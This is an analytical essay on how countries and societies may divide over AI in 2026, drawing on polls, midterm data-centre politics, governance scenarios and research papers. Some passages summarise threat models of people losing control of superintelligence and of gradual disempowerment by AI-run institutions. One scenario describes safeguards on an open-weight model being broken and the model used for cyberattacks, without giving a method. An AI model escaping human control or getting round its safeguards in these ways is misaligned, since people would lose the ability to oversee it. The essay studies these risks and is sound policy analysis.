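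Leicht and Ball (2026) put more weight on adoption. They argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can lead the race to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. Heavy use might also protect a country's access to AI. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that countries adopt AI widely, host data centres and invest in frontier companies, so that cutting them off would be expensive for the companies. The June order showed the limit of this idea, because the company's interests didn't decide the outcome once the US government had stepped in.

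Middle powers might do better by working together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that none can match the United States or China alone, but as a group they could keep a real choice between the two. ECFR wants the EU to start a club whose members share the cost of frontier development. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes a smaller alliance of India, France and Japan, which would combine Indian talent, French low-carbon computing and Japanese hardware. The group could demand better terms from Washington by threatening to switch to open-weight models.

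The proposed AI club is modeled on Airbus, which European countries formed because none could compete with American planemakers alone. Airbus suggests that such cooperation can work, but slowly. It was founded in 1970 and didn't deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. An AI club would also be easy to divide. Stanford FSI warns that Washington might see an independent technology stack as a security challenge and offer countries separate deals to prevent it. Any member that would do better under such a deal than in the club would be tempted to leave.

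### Whether many institutions are better than one

Some people who expect a patchwork also want one. They think several overlapping institutions would be safer than a single global authority, because a mistake in one would not undermine all the others. Countries could try different rules and copy the ones that worked. Small groups of countries could also act before everyone agreed, as Singapore is doing by testing models jointly with other countries' AI safety institutes.

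Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp tested this kind of argument against the history of other international regimes in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They found that efficiency and political power favour a central body. It avoids duplicated work, governments find it harder to ignore, and a small foreign ministry can follow one organisation more easily than many. But a central body can be slow and brittle, and strict rules put countries off joining it.

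Other considerations, such as forum shopping, depend on the design. A government that forum shops takes an issue to whichever body will give it the answer it wants. This can weaken rules, but it can also get round a deadlock. When UN weapons talks on landmines stalled in the 1990s, campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated a ban elsewhere, although the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

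Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed central regime for a coherent set of issues could do good, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and wanted researchers to watch whether the separate institutions organised themselves or proved inadequate, so their paper supports fragmentation only conditionally. Joint testing is a sign of self-organisation, while American pressure on countries to keep out of rival projects is a sign against it. The absence of most UN members from the major AI initiatives also suggests that having many forums doesn't automatically give poorer countries a voice.

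### Whether AI will spread slowly

A patchwork is also more likely to last if AI changes the world gradually. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, with effects that will take decades. A technology can be normal in this sense and still be important, as electricity and the internet are.

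They separate steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then users adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. The last step is slow even when the first is fast. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines, which took decades. Safety rules slow adoption further in areas such as medicine, where mistakes can cause serious harm.

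If this is right, a country that lags a year behind the frontier would lose little, because its hospitals and tax offices would take much longer than that to change anyway. Each government would have time to fit AI to its own institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that suit a world in which countries take different paths. They prefer building resilience, such as through better defences and many independent defenders, to trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

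The rapid progress of models in 2026 doesn't refute them, since they distinguish what AI can do in a test from how widely people use it. A more serious problem is that some uses need very little adoption. A hospital may take ten years to adopt AI, but a criminal can use it to attack the hospital within days of adopting it. Governments also may not treat AI as normal even if it is. The June order interrupted access for users in many countries because officials feared what the models could do, regardless of how slowly most businesses were adopting them.

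### Good and bad versions of the patchwork

"The Plateau", one of the scenarios by Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, starts from something close to the normal-technology view. Developers run short of high-quality data and investors lose interest. Smaller models become common, and people can run them on a laptop or adapt them to a local language. In 2027 the leading company tries one last training run with five times the compute of any public model. The scenario has two endings, depending on whether the run works.

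In "A Bright Winter", the new model is only slightly better. AI shares collapse, but open-source alternatives keep prices low and most people have time to adapt. Cybercrime rises, though large organisations defend themselves well. By 2029 AI is a widely available and rather ordinary tool.

In "Decentralised Mayhem", the run succeeds, and four months later another company releases an open-weight model that is about as good. It has safeguards against misuse, but by December 2027 a research collective has broken them. Hackers use the altered model to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments. The United States, the EU and China then pass matching laws against publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and small firms have to buy protection from the companies that keep their models closed.

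AI is spread widely in both endings, but they differ in how much damage the models can do. "Decentralised Mayhem" also suggests that a patchwork of national approaches can undermine itself, because the harm pushes the largest powers to adopt common rules on open models.

Pavel and colleagues at RAND take the bad version further in "The Wild Frontier", where AGI is cheap and easy to build. Export controls fail, and powerful models spread through theft or open release to states, companies, criminals and political radicals. Some of them train dangerous systems that more careful developers would avoid. Governments have to deal with all of this at once. The courses countries choose matter less, because governments no longer control much of what happens.

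The scenario resembles what Americans feared in the 1960s, that many countries would soon have nuclear weapons. Only nine have them today, so wide proliferation is not inevitable. But a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, while anyone can copy a file of AI model weights.

In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", developers in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but governments keep much more control. Wide access makes societies more resilient, because defenders have good tools too. The EU and the United States agree on fairly united rules that let companies deploy AGI quickly in both markets, and they limit rivals' access to chips. For this scenario to happen, AGI must be safe enough to sell and profitable enough to keep investors interested, and allies must go on cooperating with Washington. Continued cooperation looks less likely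 after June 2026, when the American order cut off allies along with everyone else.

### Whether sovereignty without a frontier model is only nominal

Leicht makes the main objection to the patchwork. If the best AI gives its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and the United States is too unpredictable to rely on, then a country without its own frontier model is at the mercy of those that have one, and any strategy that does not give it one is "sovereignty theatre". He accepts that both premises are open to dispute and has argued against them himself, but he thinks the evidence of 2026 increasingly supports them.

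One reply is that a country can become more independent without having a frontier developer. If foreign access were cut off, a ministry that uses a foreign model over the internet could lose it overnight, while one that runs an open-weight model on its own machines could carry on, even if the model was a year old.

How useful an old model is depends on the job. Some jobs have a roughly fixed difficulty, so a model that translates benefit forms well will still do so when a better one exists elsewhere. Other jobs are contests, in which an opponent's progress makes a country's own tools less effective. If frontier capability doubled every four months, a model that was at the frontier a year ago would be behind by a factor of eight, and a country relying on it to defend its power grid might be in serious trouble. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, is similarly unsure that every use will need the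 best AI, but thinks enough uses might need it that a responsible government shouldn't give up access.

The objection is therefore strong for cyberdefence and military planning, but fairly weak for schools, courts and most offices. A middle power could run its schools, courts and most offices on models it holds itself, and bargain for frontier access for defence. It would have to decide which uses belong in each group, and Stanford FSI finds that governments have often left this question unresolved.

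## The view that the main split will run inside societies

Some writers expect the sharpest conflict over AI to be between people whose income or daily life depends on it and people who lose work to it or want nothing to do with it. These groups can live in the same town. A government that sorts its uses of AI by whether they need a frontier model assumes that its citizens broadly agree about what AI is for, and these writers expect that agreement to break down. Governments would still compete, but each would represent a divided country, and its policy could change whenever a different group prevailed.

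### Jedlička's mechanisms

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a detailed recent case for this view in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He objects to scenarios in which AI spreads through society without resistance, and describes several social mechanisms that could speed up, slow down or redirect AI.

The first is interpretation: people act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Similarly, a bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička argues that when a company cuts jobs, whether AI caused the cuts matters less than whether the public thinks it did. Many people are ready to think so. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024.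 If students avoid accountancy because of this belief, firms that can't find accountants will have more reason to automate the work.

Beliefs have more effect once people organise around them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. In the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks that workers who lose jobs to AI may organise better than earlier workers did, because many are highly skilled professionals. But mobilisation on one side encourages it on the other. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and businesses depend on AI's expansion, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or control over their lives. Redistribution or protected jobs might prevent this conflict.

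Lock-in makes early choices hard to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a fight between railway companies over track width. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty. Jedlička expects early decisions about AI, such as whether to release models' weights, to have similarly lasting effects. Lock-in could also deepen a domestic split. If taxes from a data centre pay for a town's schools, its residents have a reason to defend AI that people in the next town don't.

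Jedlička suggests that attachment could create political defenders of AI, while reactance could create opponents. Attachment is the bond people form with someone or something that responds to them. Jedlička cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children became strongly attached to robots at home within days, although the robots couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened, so a person who feels watched or steered by AI may reject it altogether.

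This is the most speculative part of his argument, since a study of children and robots is weak evidence of how adults will vote. Still, in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 10 per cent of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support, and 4 per cent, or about ten million people, said they used them for companionship.

### The social singularity

Jedlička thinks social upheaval could come before the technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. Most writers who use the idea expect society to change when that point arrives, or afterwards. Jedlička's "social singularity" happens when the expectation of powerful AI provokes responses strong enough to redirect how AI is built, used or governed. Ordinary protest or slow regulation wouldn't be enough.

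A prediction of superhuman AI could therefore prove false because it frightened enough people into preventing it. Governments might also ignore the warnings, or suppress a revolt and emerge stronger. A country could also have a serious conflict over AI even if progress stalled, because people would be reacting to what they expected.

Jedlička gives no threshold for how strong a response must be to count as a social singularity, so a historian could later apply the label to almost any large change in policy. It helps to ask what people were reacting to. Most residents who fight a data centre are worried about its effect on water or electricity bills, so they are a poor example. Fear of mass unemployment is a better one, because most of the expected job losses haven't happened.

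### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future with much less conflict. It argues that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because they need people. In the United States, pay for labour accounts for about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending for about 70 per cent, so firms have to attract workers and customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

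If AI took over most of this work, institutions would need people less and have less reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with states that live on oil revenue and can listen less to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. This could happen without any AI seizing power, because companies and governments that kept humans in charge would fall behind those that didn't. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to write the laws and explain what they meant. Protest would lose its force because an AI-run security service could predict unrest and shut it down early.

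They anticipate the objection that people would notice and stop this. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and so become wealthier still. Jedlička replies that all the feedback in this story reinforces the trend, although people have often pushed back against disruptive technologies.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that workers' share of income will fall even as the economy grows, and that governments will respond less and less to the public. Jedlička instead expects organised resistance, possibly violent, with reversals in some countries but not others.

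The successful protests of 2026 look more like the future Jedlička describes, but they don't refute gradual disempowerment. People still do most of the work and pay most of the taxes, so protest should work under either theory. A better test would compare places that depend on AI companies for revenue with similar places that don't. If the dependent governments came to ignore their residents and the others didn't, that would be good evidence for gradual disempowerment. Both theories could also be right at different times. Jedlička accepts that a sudden revolt might follow decades of gradual decline, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a revolt that late would probably fail.

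### Cosmists, Terrans and refusers

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis took the idea of internal conflict much further in his 2005 book *The Artilect War*. He used "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. De Garis expected humanity to divide into Cosmists, who would see building artilects as an almost religious duty, and Terrans, who would fight to prevent it because artilects might exterminate everyone. He thought the Terrans would have to strike before the machines became too powerful to stop, and that a war fought with late twenty-first-century weapons could kill billions.

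De Garis was right that compromise is difficult when one side believes that losing means extinction. But his war requires two large groups that would each regard a partial victory as worthless. An October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that 33 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, which makes many people potential Terrans. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted it to slow down, and people can bargain over how much.

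The technologist Avi Bar-Zeev (2026) offers a milder forecast, in which he expects people to form three groups. Enthusiasts will hand decisions and even memories to AI. Refusers will reject it and may be shut out of things as simple as shopping. Between them will be late adopters, who use AI once it has proved its value or when they can't avoid it. He hopes this middle group will be the largest, because he thinks growth at either extreme could bring serious conflict and eventually a permanent division resembling castes.

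His essay is one of more than 200 in a 2026 report on how people might adapt to AI. The contributors are not a representative sample, even of experts, so their essays show what informed people can imagine rather than what is likely.

Survey data can't yet show how large his groups are. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 51 per cent of American adults didn't use chatbots, 25 per cent used them several times a week or less, and 24 per cent used them daily. Many non-users may just not have found a reason to start. Heavy users aren't necessarily enthusiasts either, since some use AI because their employer tells them to.

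### American opinion in 2026

The American parties have swapped places on AI. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the percentage in each party, including independents who lean towards it, who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 |
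| 2026 | 49 | 56 |

The gap in 2026 was half the size of the one in 2021 and in the opposite direction. Most of the change since 2023 was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. This could be the beginning of a partisan split, with the most committed voters responding to President Trump's support for the industry.

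Even so, the parties agree on a good deal. In a September poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In the same survey, eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), and most people in both parties share these aims.

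Attitudes to AI differ more by age than by income. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. Similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality, so there is little sign so far that the rich are more confident about AI than the poor.

Occupation should matter a great deal if Jedlička is right about AI-loyalists. Polls offer only indirect evidence. CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways, but also that more workers expect it to make their own work easier than harder. People in the AI industry are divided too. AI workers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and some company leaders have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A programmer at a frontier developer may fear AI even though her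 salary depends on it.

Many people also hold both views at once. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society, but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally. Opinions can also change quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found 42 per cent favourable and 51 per cent unfavourable in September, then 46 and 45 per cent in October. Some of that change may be sampling error, but opinion looks less fixed than if people had settled into camps.

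### Data centres and the November midterms

Much of the organised opposition in 2026 was to data centres. Levy's *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (2026) describes conservative ranchers and farmers joining left-leaning environmental groups over water, pollution and the loss of farmland. In New Mexico, environmentalists challenged well permits for a $165 billion complex planned by Oracle and OpenAI, while farmers worried about their water rights. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports that more than 500 local jurisdictions had passed moratoriums or bans before the November elections.

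In 2025 the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, called the state the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing them, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called his policy a pause "in name only", promised her own moratorium and won (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

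Voters approved restrictions on data centers, ranging from outright bans to zoning changes, in 44 of the 45 local referendums with complete counts, according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. Truthout counts 40 of 41.

AI's role in the congressional elections is harder to judge, because poll results depend on the question asked. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll in which fewer than 1 per cent named AI and data centres as their most important issue. Voters can care about data centres and still vote mainly on the cost of living. CBS News (2026) concludes from its exit polls that the election was largely about the economy and Trump. AI probably helped Democrats slightly, especially where they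 could link data centres to electricity bills.

It had a clearer effect on politicians. In one count reported by KSL, 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centres, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. In Wisconsin, pressure from a Republican opponent led the Democrat David Crowley to drop his opposition to a moratorium.

The campaign also provides an example of Jedlička's counter-mobilisation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections), raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 to support industry-friendly politicians. A rival network, Public First, has ties to Anthropic and supports stricter rules (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). The two biggest AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries but put only 5 per cent of their direct spending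 into contested general elections (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

The industry's money helped some candidates win primaries. But the industry's retreat in the autumn is evidence against a simple version of the feedback loop in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which wealth from AI buys political support for more AI. At least in 2026, the industry was unpopular enough that its support could hurt a candidate.

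### States against Washington

Many US states want stricter AI regulation than the federal government does. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills over their last two sessions, and Republicans in Washington have tried to block state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but Trump can veto what they pass, so the Cato Institute expects state legislatures to do more.

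State laws on data centres and state laws on AI models can divide the country in different ways. If a state bans data centres, developers can build elsewhere, and its residents can go on using the same chatbots as everyone else. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects new rules to divide the country into areas that are open to data centres and areas that aren't. If a large state sets safety rules for models, however, a developer may find it easier to follow them everywhere than to build a separate model for that state. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that one state's law could then become national policy in practice. That possibility gives people who can't get stricter rules from the federal government a reason to seek them in California or New York.

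### Whether the divisions form lasting camps

Divisions inside a society are most dangerous when people who disagree about AI also differ in party, class, region and way of life. Divisions that cut across one another are less dangerous because opponents on one issue need each other's votes on another.

In late 2026, the American divisions mostly cut across one another. Majorities in both Republican and Democratic states opposed new data centres nearby. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters did too, but still voted mainly for Republicans. The day after the elections, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the highest-ranking Republican to back a national moratorium on data centres, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026). So far, the conflict is more between a broad, uneasy public and a much smaller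 alliance of companies, investors and the White House than between two large camps.

The division between political parties is the most likely to harden. Most of the largest technology donors gave mainly to Republicans, Democrats won elections while attacking those donors, and the views of the most liberal and most conservative people are already diverging. If Democrats come to see AI as Republican and Republicans come to see it as Democratic, people may form opinions about AI without thinking much about it. Large job losses could instead unite workers from both parties against the industry.

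### How a domestic split changes foreign policy

In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam compared diplomacy to a game at two tables, one with foreign governments and one with constituents at home. A leader can agree abroad only to what enough people at home will accept.

Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, and Republican voters care more than Democrats about competing with China. A change of party could therefore change American foreign policy on AI, though it is less obvious in which direction. CBS News found that Americans want AI to slow down but also want the United States to develop it faster than China. The country can do both only if China slows down too. One president might pursue that through an agreement and another through tighter chip controls, and each could claim public support.

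Local opposition can also push AI infrastructure abroad. The Cato Institute cites Google's $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia as a sign of where investment may go, though Google may have had other reasons. The November chip rule already favours American companies in Malaysia. As they put more computing power there, Malaysia's politics and relations with China will matter more to Washington.

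A close split also makes a government's promises less reliable. A US treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make weaker agreements alone, but the next president can usually abandon them, so a foreign government may hold back concessions until it sees who wins the next election. Division can occasionally help a president get better terms, however, because the other side knows that a hostile Senate would reject anything less.

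## Why countries respond differently, and whether competition makes them alike

Elections can change what a country wants from AI, but they don't explain why countries want different things. A driver is a condition that makes one scenario more likely than another. Six drivers seem especially important for divergence: leaders' beliefs about AI, fear of rivals, public trust, economic exposure and access to compute, political institutions, and past choices that are hard to reverse. There is a serious argument that these drivers won't matter for long, because a country that rejects a useful technology falls behind those that adopt it.

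### What leaders believe AI will become

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort experts' public statements into three groups:

- The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) will be able to disable its rivals' defences cheaply and stay on top.
- The extinction doctrine expects equally fast progress, but holds that people will lose control of superintelligence and probably die out or lose power for good.
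- The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over many human tasks, perhaps nearly all of them, without letting one country defeat all the others or ending civilisation.

These beliefs support different policies. A leader who accepts the dominance doctrine has a reason to race, or to sabotage whoever is ahead, which favours two blocs or a single dominant power. A leader who accepts the extinction doctrine has nothing to gain from winning and should want every country to stop, including her own, which favours common governance. Under the replacement doctrine, the main problems are unemployment, concentrated wealth and mass manipulation. Each government can handle these on its own, so this doctrine favours a patchwork, or conflict inside societies if governments handle the problems badly.

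The dominance and extinction doctrines differ mainly on whether the people who build superintelligence can control it. A government could therefore switch from racing to seeking a treaty without changing its mind about how powerful AI will be. Two governments that agree about AI's power could also misread each other. If one proposes a halt because it fears extinction, a rival that accepts the dominance doctrine may suspect a trick to gain time.

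But Amadori and colleagues studied experts, many of whom hedge between the doctrines. (Andrea Miotti, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, which calls for a ban on superintelligence, so he isn't neutral.) RAND's crisis exercises, in which participants' advice depended on how they understood AGI, are better evidence that beliefs affect policy. But real leaders' beliefs may partly follow from their interests. The idea that whichever country leads in AI wins everything is more attractive in a country that is leading, and a government with no frontier developer has reason to hope that the frontier won't matter much.

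### Fear of rivals

Fear of rivals feeds the security dilemma and so makes a split into two blocs more likely, and that fear depends on how strong the rival seems. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Public First poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which most people thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability. *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026) reports that more than a third of Americans see China as the world leader. Yet Business Standard reported in October 2026 that China still trailed the best American technology. American politicians who want to spend more or regulate less can therefore appeal to a fear of falling behind even while their country leads.

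These polls measure perceived capability, which is only part of what makes a country seem threatening. A Ghanaian who thinks China is ahead may be pleased to have a cheaper supplier. Canada doesn't fear American AI the way China does, although the AI is equally capable. To feel threatened, a country also needs some reason to expect hostility, such as a territorial dispute, and most pairs of countries have none. A patchwork of responses therefore remains quite possible among states that aren't rivals.

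### Public trust

People who trust their regulators will more readily accept AI in hospitals or policing, while those who don't may demand bans or refuse to use AI even where the law allows it.

The best cross-national figures come from Pew, an American polling organisation. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers 25 countries, with 28,333 respondents outside the United States and separate American samples of 3,605 and 5,023. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people how much they trusted various powers "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The possible answers were a lot, some, not too much, none at all and not sure.

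A median of 55 per cent had at least some trust in their own country. The figure was 89 per cent in India and 22 per cent in Greece. Among Americans, 44 per cent trusted their country and 47 per cent distrusted it.

Pew put the same questions to 13,696 adults in 12 other countries in 2026. The two surveys gave very different pictures of the major powers:

| Median percentage who trust each power to regulate AI | 25 countries, 2025 | 12 countries, 2026 |
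|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53 | 34 |
| United States | 37 | 35 |
| China | 27 | 43 |

The two surveys have no country in common, so they can't show how trust in China changed in any one place. The 2025 group included much of Europe, while most of the 2026 group were middle-income countries, where people tend to like China more. Pew's results therefore don't support Business Standard's conclusion that people in middle-income countries were coming to trust China more on AI.

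Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) also suggests that people's trust in a country to regulate AI reflects its general reputation more than its AI policy. In Peru, 57 per cent of those with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26 per cent of those with an unfavourable view, and presumably few in either group had read China's AI rules. Reputations can also change quickly. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) found that views of the United States worsened after President Trump's second term began. A bloc that relied on public goodwill towards its leading country would therefore be fragile.

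On balance, the trust figures point to a patchwork. In half of the 12 countries, people trusted their own government more than any of the three powers. The Philippines, which has joined the American-led group, was the only country where people trusted the United States more than both China and the EU. Trust also corresponds poorly to who supplies a country's technology. Malaysians trusted China most, although many of their data centres run on American chips.

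Comparisons between countries need care because interview methods and question wording can affect the results. In 2025, Pew interviewed people by telephone in most rich countries and face to face in most poorer ones, and some people may be reluctant to criticise their government to a stranger at the door. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighed concern across the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. Pew's 37-country survey, which asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life, found concern well ahead. Both findings can be right, since a person can expect AI to do good and still find it unsettling. In Pew's survey the largest group, a median of 41 per cent, was equally concerned and excited, according to IOL's *IA vai roubar empregos?*.

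### Economic exposure and access to compute

A country with many accountants, programmers and call-centre workers has more to gain from AI than a country of small farmers, and more people who could lose their jobs. If these workers vote, their government will probably come under pressure earlier.

Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) compares 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income ones:

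| Median percentage who | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to reduce jobs over 20 years | 55 | 36 |
| Aren't sure about its effect on jobs | 22 | 34 |
| Expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor | 35 | 22 |
| Are more concerned than excited | 40 | 31 |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50 | 27 |

Some of the difference comes from respondents who weren't sure. Without them, about 71 per cent of respondents in high-income countries and 55 per cent in middle-income countries expect fewer jobs, so the gap narrows only from 19 points to about 16. These percentages are approximate because each divides one median by another.

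Awareness of AI could explain some of the remaining difference. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that in around half the countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect job losses. If awareness increases worry, people in poorer countries may become more worried as AI becomes more familiar, which would narrow the difference between countries even if no one's job had changed.

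Opinion can also change within a year. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Swedes under 35 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 24 to 45 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026). As long as countries have different economies, differences in exposure favour the patchwork view. Within a country, they favour a domestic split, because people with different exposure, such as programmers and farmers, vote in the same elections.

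Access to compute affects how a government can respond to AI. A country with frontier developers can order them to test a model or delay its release. One that only buys AI can refuse a product but has little influence over how it was made. If compute stays scarce, other countries will depend on the few that control it, which makes blocs or a dominant power more likely. If good models become cheap to run, more governments can choose for themselves.

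Having something to offer in return helps. Indonesia, which has nickel and copper, has joined China's AI organisation while also seeking American technology. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, said Indonesia should be able to belong to both sides and "choose the best system", according to Business Standard.

### Institutions and costly past choices

Public worry about AI does not lead directly to regulation. In Pew's 2025 survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, the joint highest share of any country surveyed, but US AI laws are not among the strictest in the world. South Korea had the lowest share, at 16 per cent, yet it has followed the EU's approach to regulation.

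Political institutions help explain why countries respond differently. An American law has to pass two chambers and survive a possible presidential veto, so an industry that dislikes a bill has several chances to stop it. A president can act much faster through existing powers such as export controls. In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, and most of them need the agreement of both the Parliament and a large majority of member governments. This makes laws slow to pass and hard to repeal.

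Institutions also determine how often policy changes direction. Poushter and colleagues found that 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI in 2025. Where parties alternate in power, policy may shift with some of that disagreement. Institutional differences mainly make a patchwork more likely, because countries with the same worries produce different laws. Institutions can also deepen a domestic split if a worried majority keeps failing to get what it wants.

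Lock-in affects laws as well as technology, because companies that have paid to comply with a rule may want to keep it. This driver preserves whatever forms first, so early membership of a bloc or an early national law could matter long after the original reasons for it have gone. It therefore doesn't favour any of the five views.

It is uncertain how strong this effect will be for AI. Large cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, and new models appear every few months, so buyers get regular chances to switch. Laws and trained staff last longer, so a country might well keep an outdated AI law for decades while changing its models every year.

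### The argument that competition makes countries alike

All six drivers could matter for a while and still lose out to competition. The political scientist Allan Dafoe set out a version of this argument in 2015, calling it military-economic adaptationism. It can be put in four steps:

1. Societies make different choices about technology and about how to organise themselves around it.
2. Some choices make a society richer or stronger in war.
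3. Societies that choose otherwise lose markets, territory or independence, unless they copy their rivals in time.
4. Eventually, the societies that survive are alike in the respects that competition rewards.

People still choose whether to adopt a technology, but in a competitive world they may lose their independence if they keep rejecting it. Dafoe presents this account as a special case of "sociotechnical selectionism", a broader theory in which other pressures can also determine which arrangements survive.

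He thinks the theory is compatible with much of what its opponents say, because the answer depends on how much time and territory a historian studies. A historian who studies one factory over ten years will find managers, workers and officials arguing over how to use a machine, and any of them might win, while one who compares continents over several centuries will see that almost every state ended up with factories.

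Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. This is compatible with Dafoe's argument, which is about what happens to people who don't adopt a technology after their rivals have.

The theory risks becoming circular. If "useful" technology just means whatever the survivors had, no evidence could count against the theory. To test it, a researcher has to judge how much wealth or military strength a technology gives without considering who later adopted it.

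It also barely addresses how quickly adopters pull ahead. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 3 per cent a year with a technology while the other grows by 2 per cent without it. The adopter takes about 71 years to become twice as large as the other. If the technology instead raises its growth to 7 per cent, this takes less than 15 years. A government could ignore the slower divergence for several generations, but it would notice the faster one within a single political career.

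In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas collects surprising technological differences between premodern societies and argues that more paths were open than people tend to assume. These cases show that a society can work without a technology that seems obvious in hindsight, but many premodern societies had little contact with rivals who used it. A better test of Dafoe's theory would be societies that knew about a technology, could have adopted it, and turned it down.

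### Genetically modified crops in the United States and Europe

American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) soya and maize on a large scale in 1996. Today they plant GM varieties on more than 90 per cent of their soya, maize and cotton land. European farmers could have done the same, but outside Spain and Portugal they grow almost no GM crops.

Several of the drivers helped make American and European regulation of genetically modified (GM) crops different. American regulators mostly applied existing laws and looked at the traits of the finished plant. The EU had decided in 1990 that the use of genetic engineering was enough to require special approval. In 1996, after years of saying beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The first shipments of American GM soya arrived in Europe that year, when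 trust in food regulators was very low.

The United States tried to end the difference through the World Trade Organization. The EU approved no new GM products from 1998 to 2004, and the United States, Canada and Argentina filed complaints. They largely won in 2006, when a panel found that the EU had caused undue delay. Europe resumed approvals but still didn't plant the crops. In 2015 the EU let its members ban farmers from growing even approved varieties, and more than half did.

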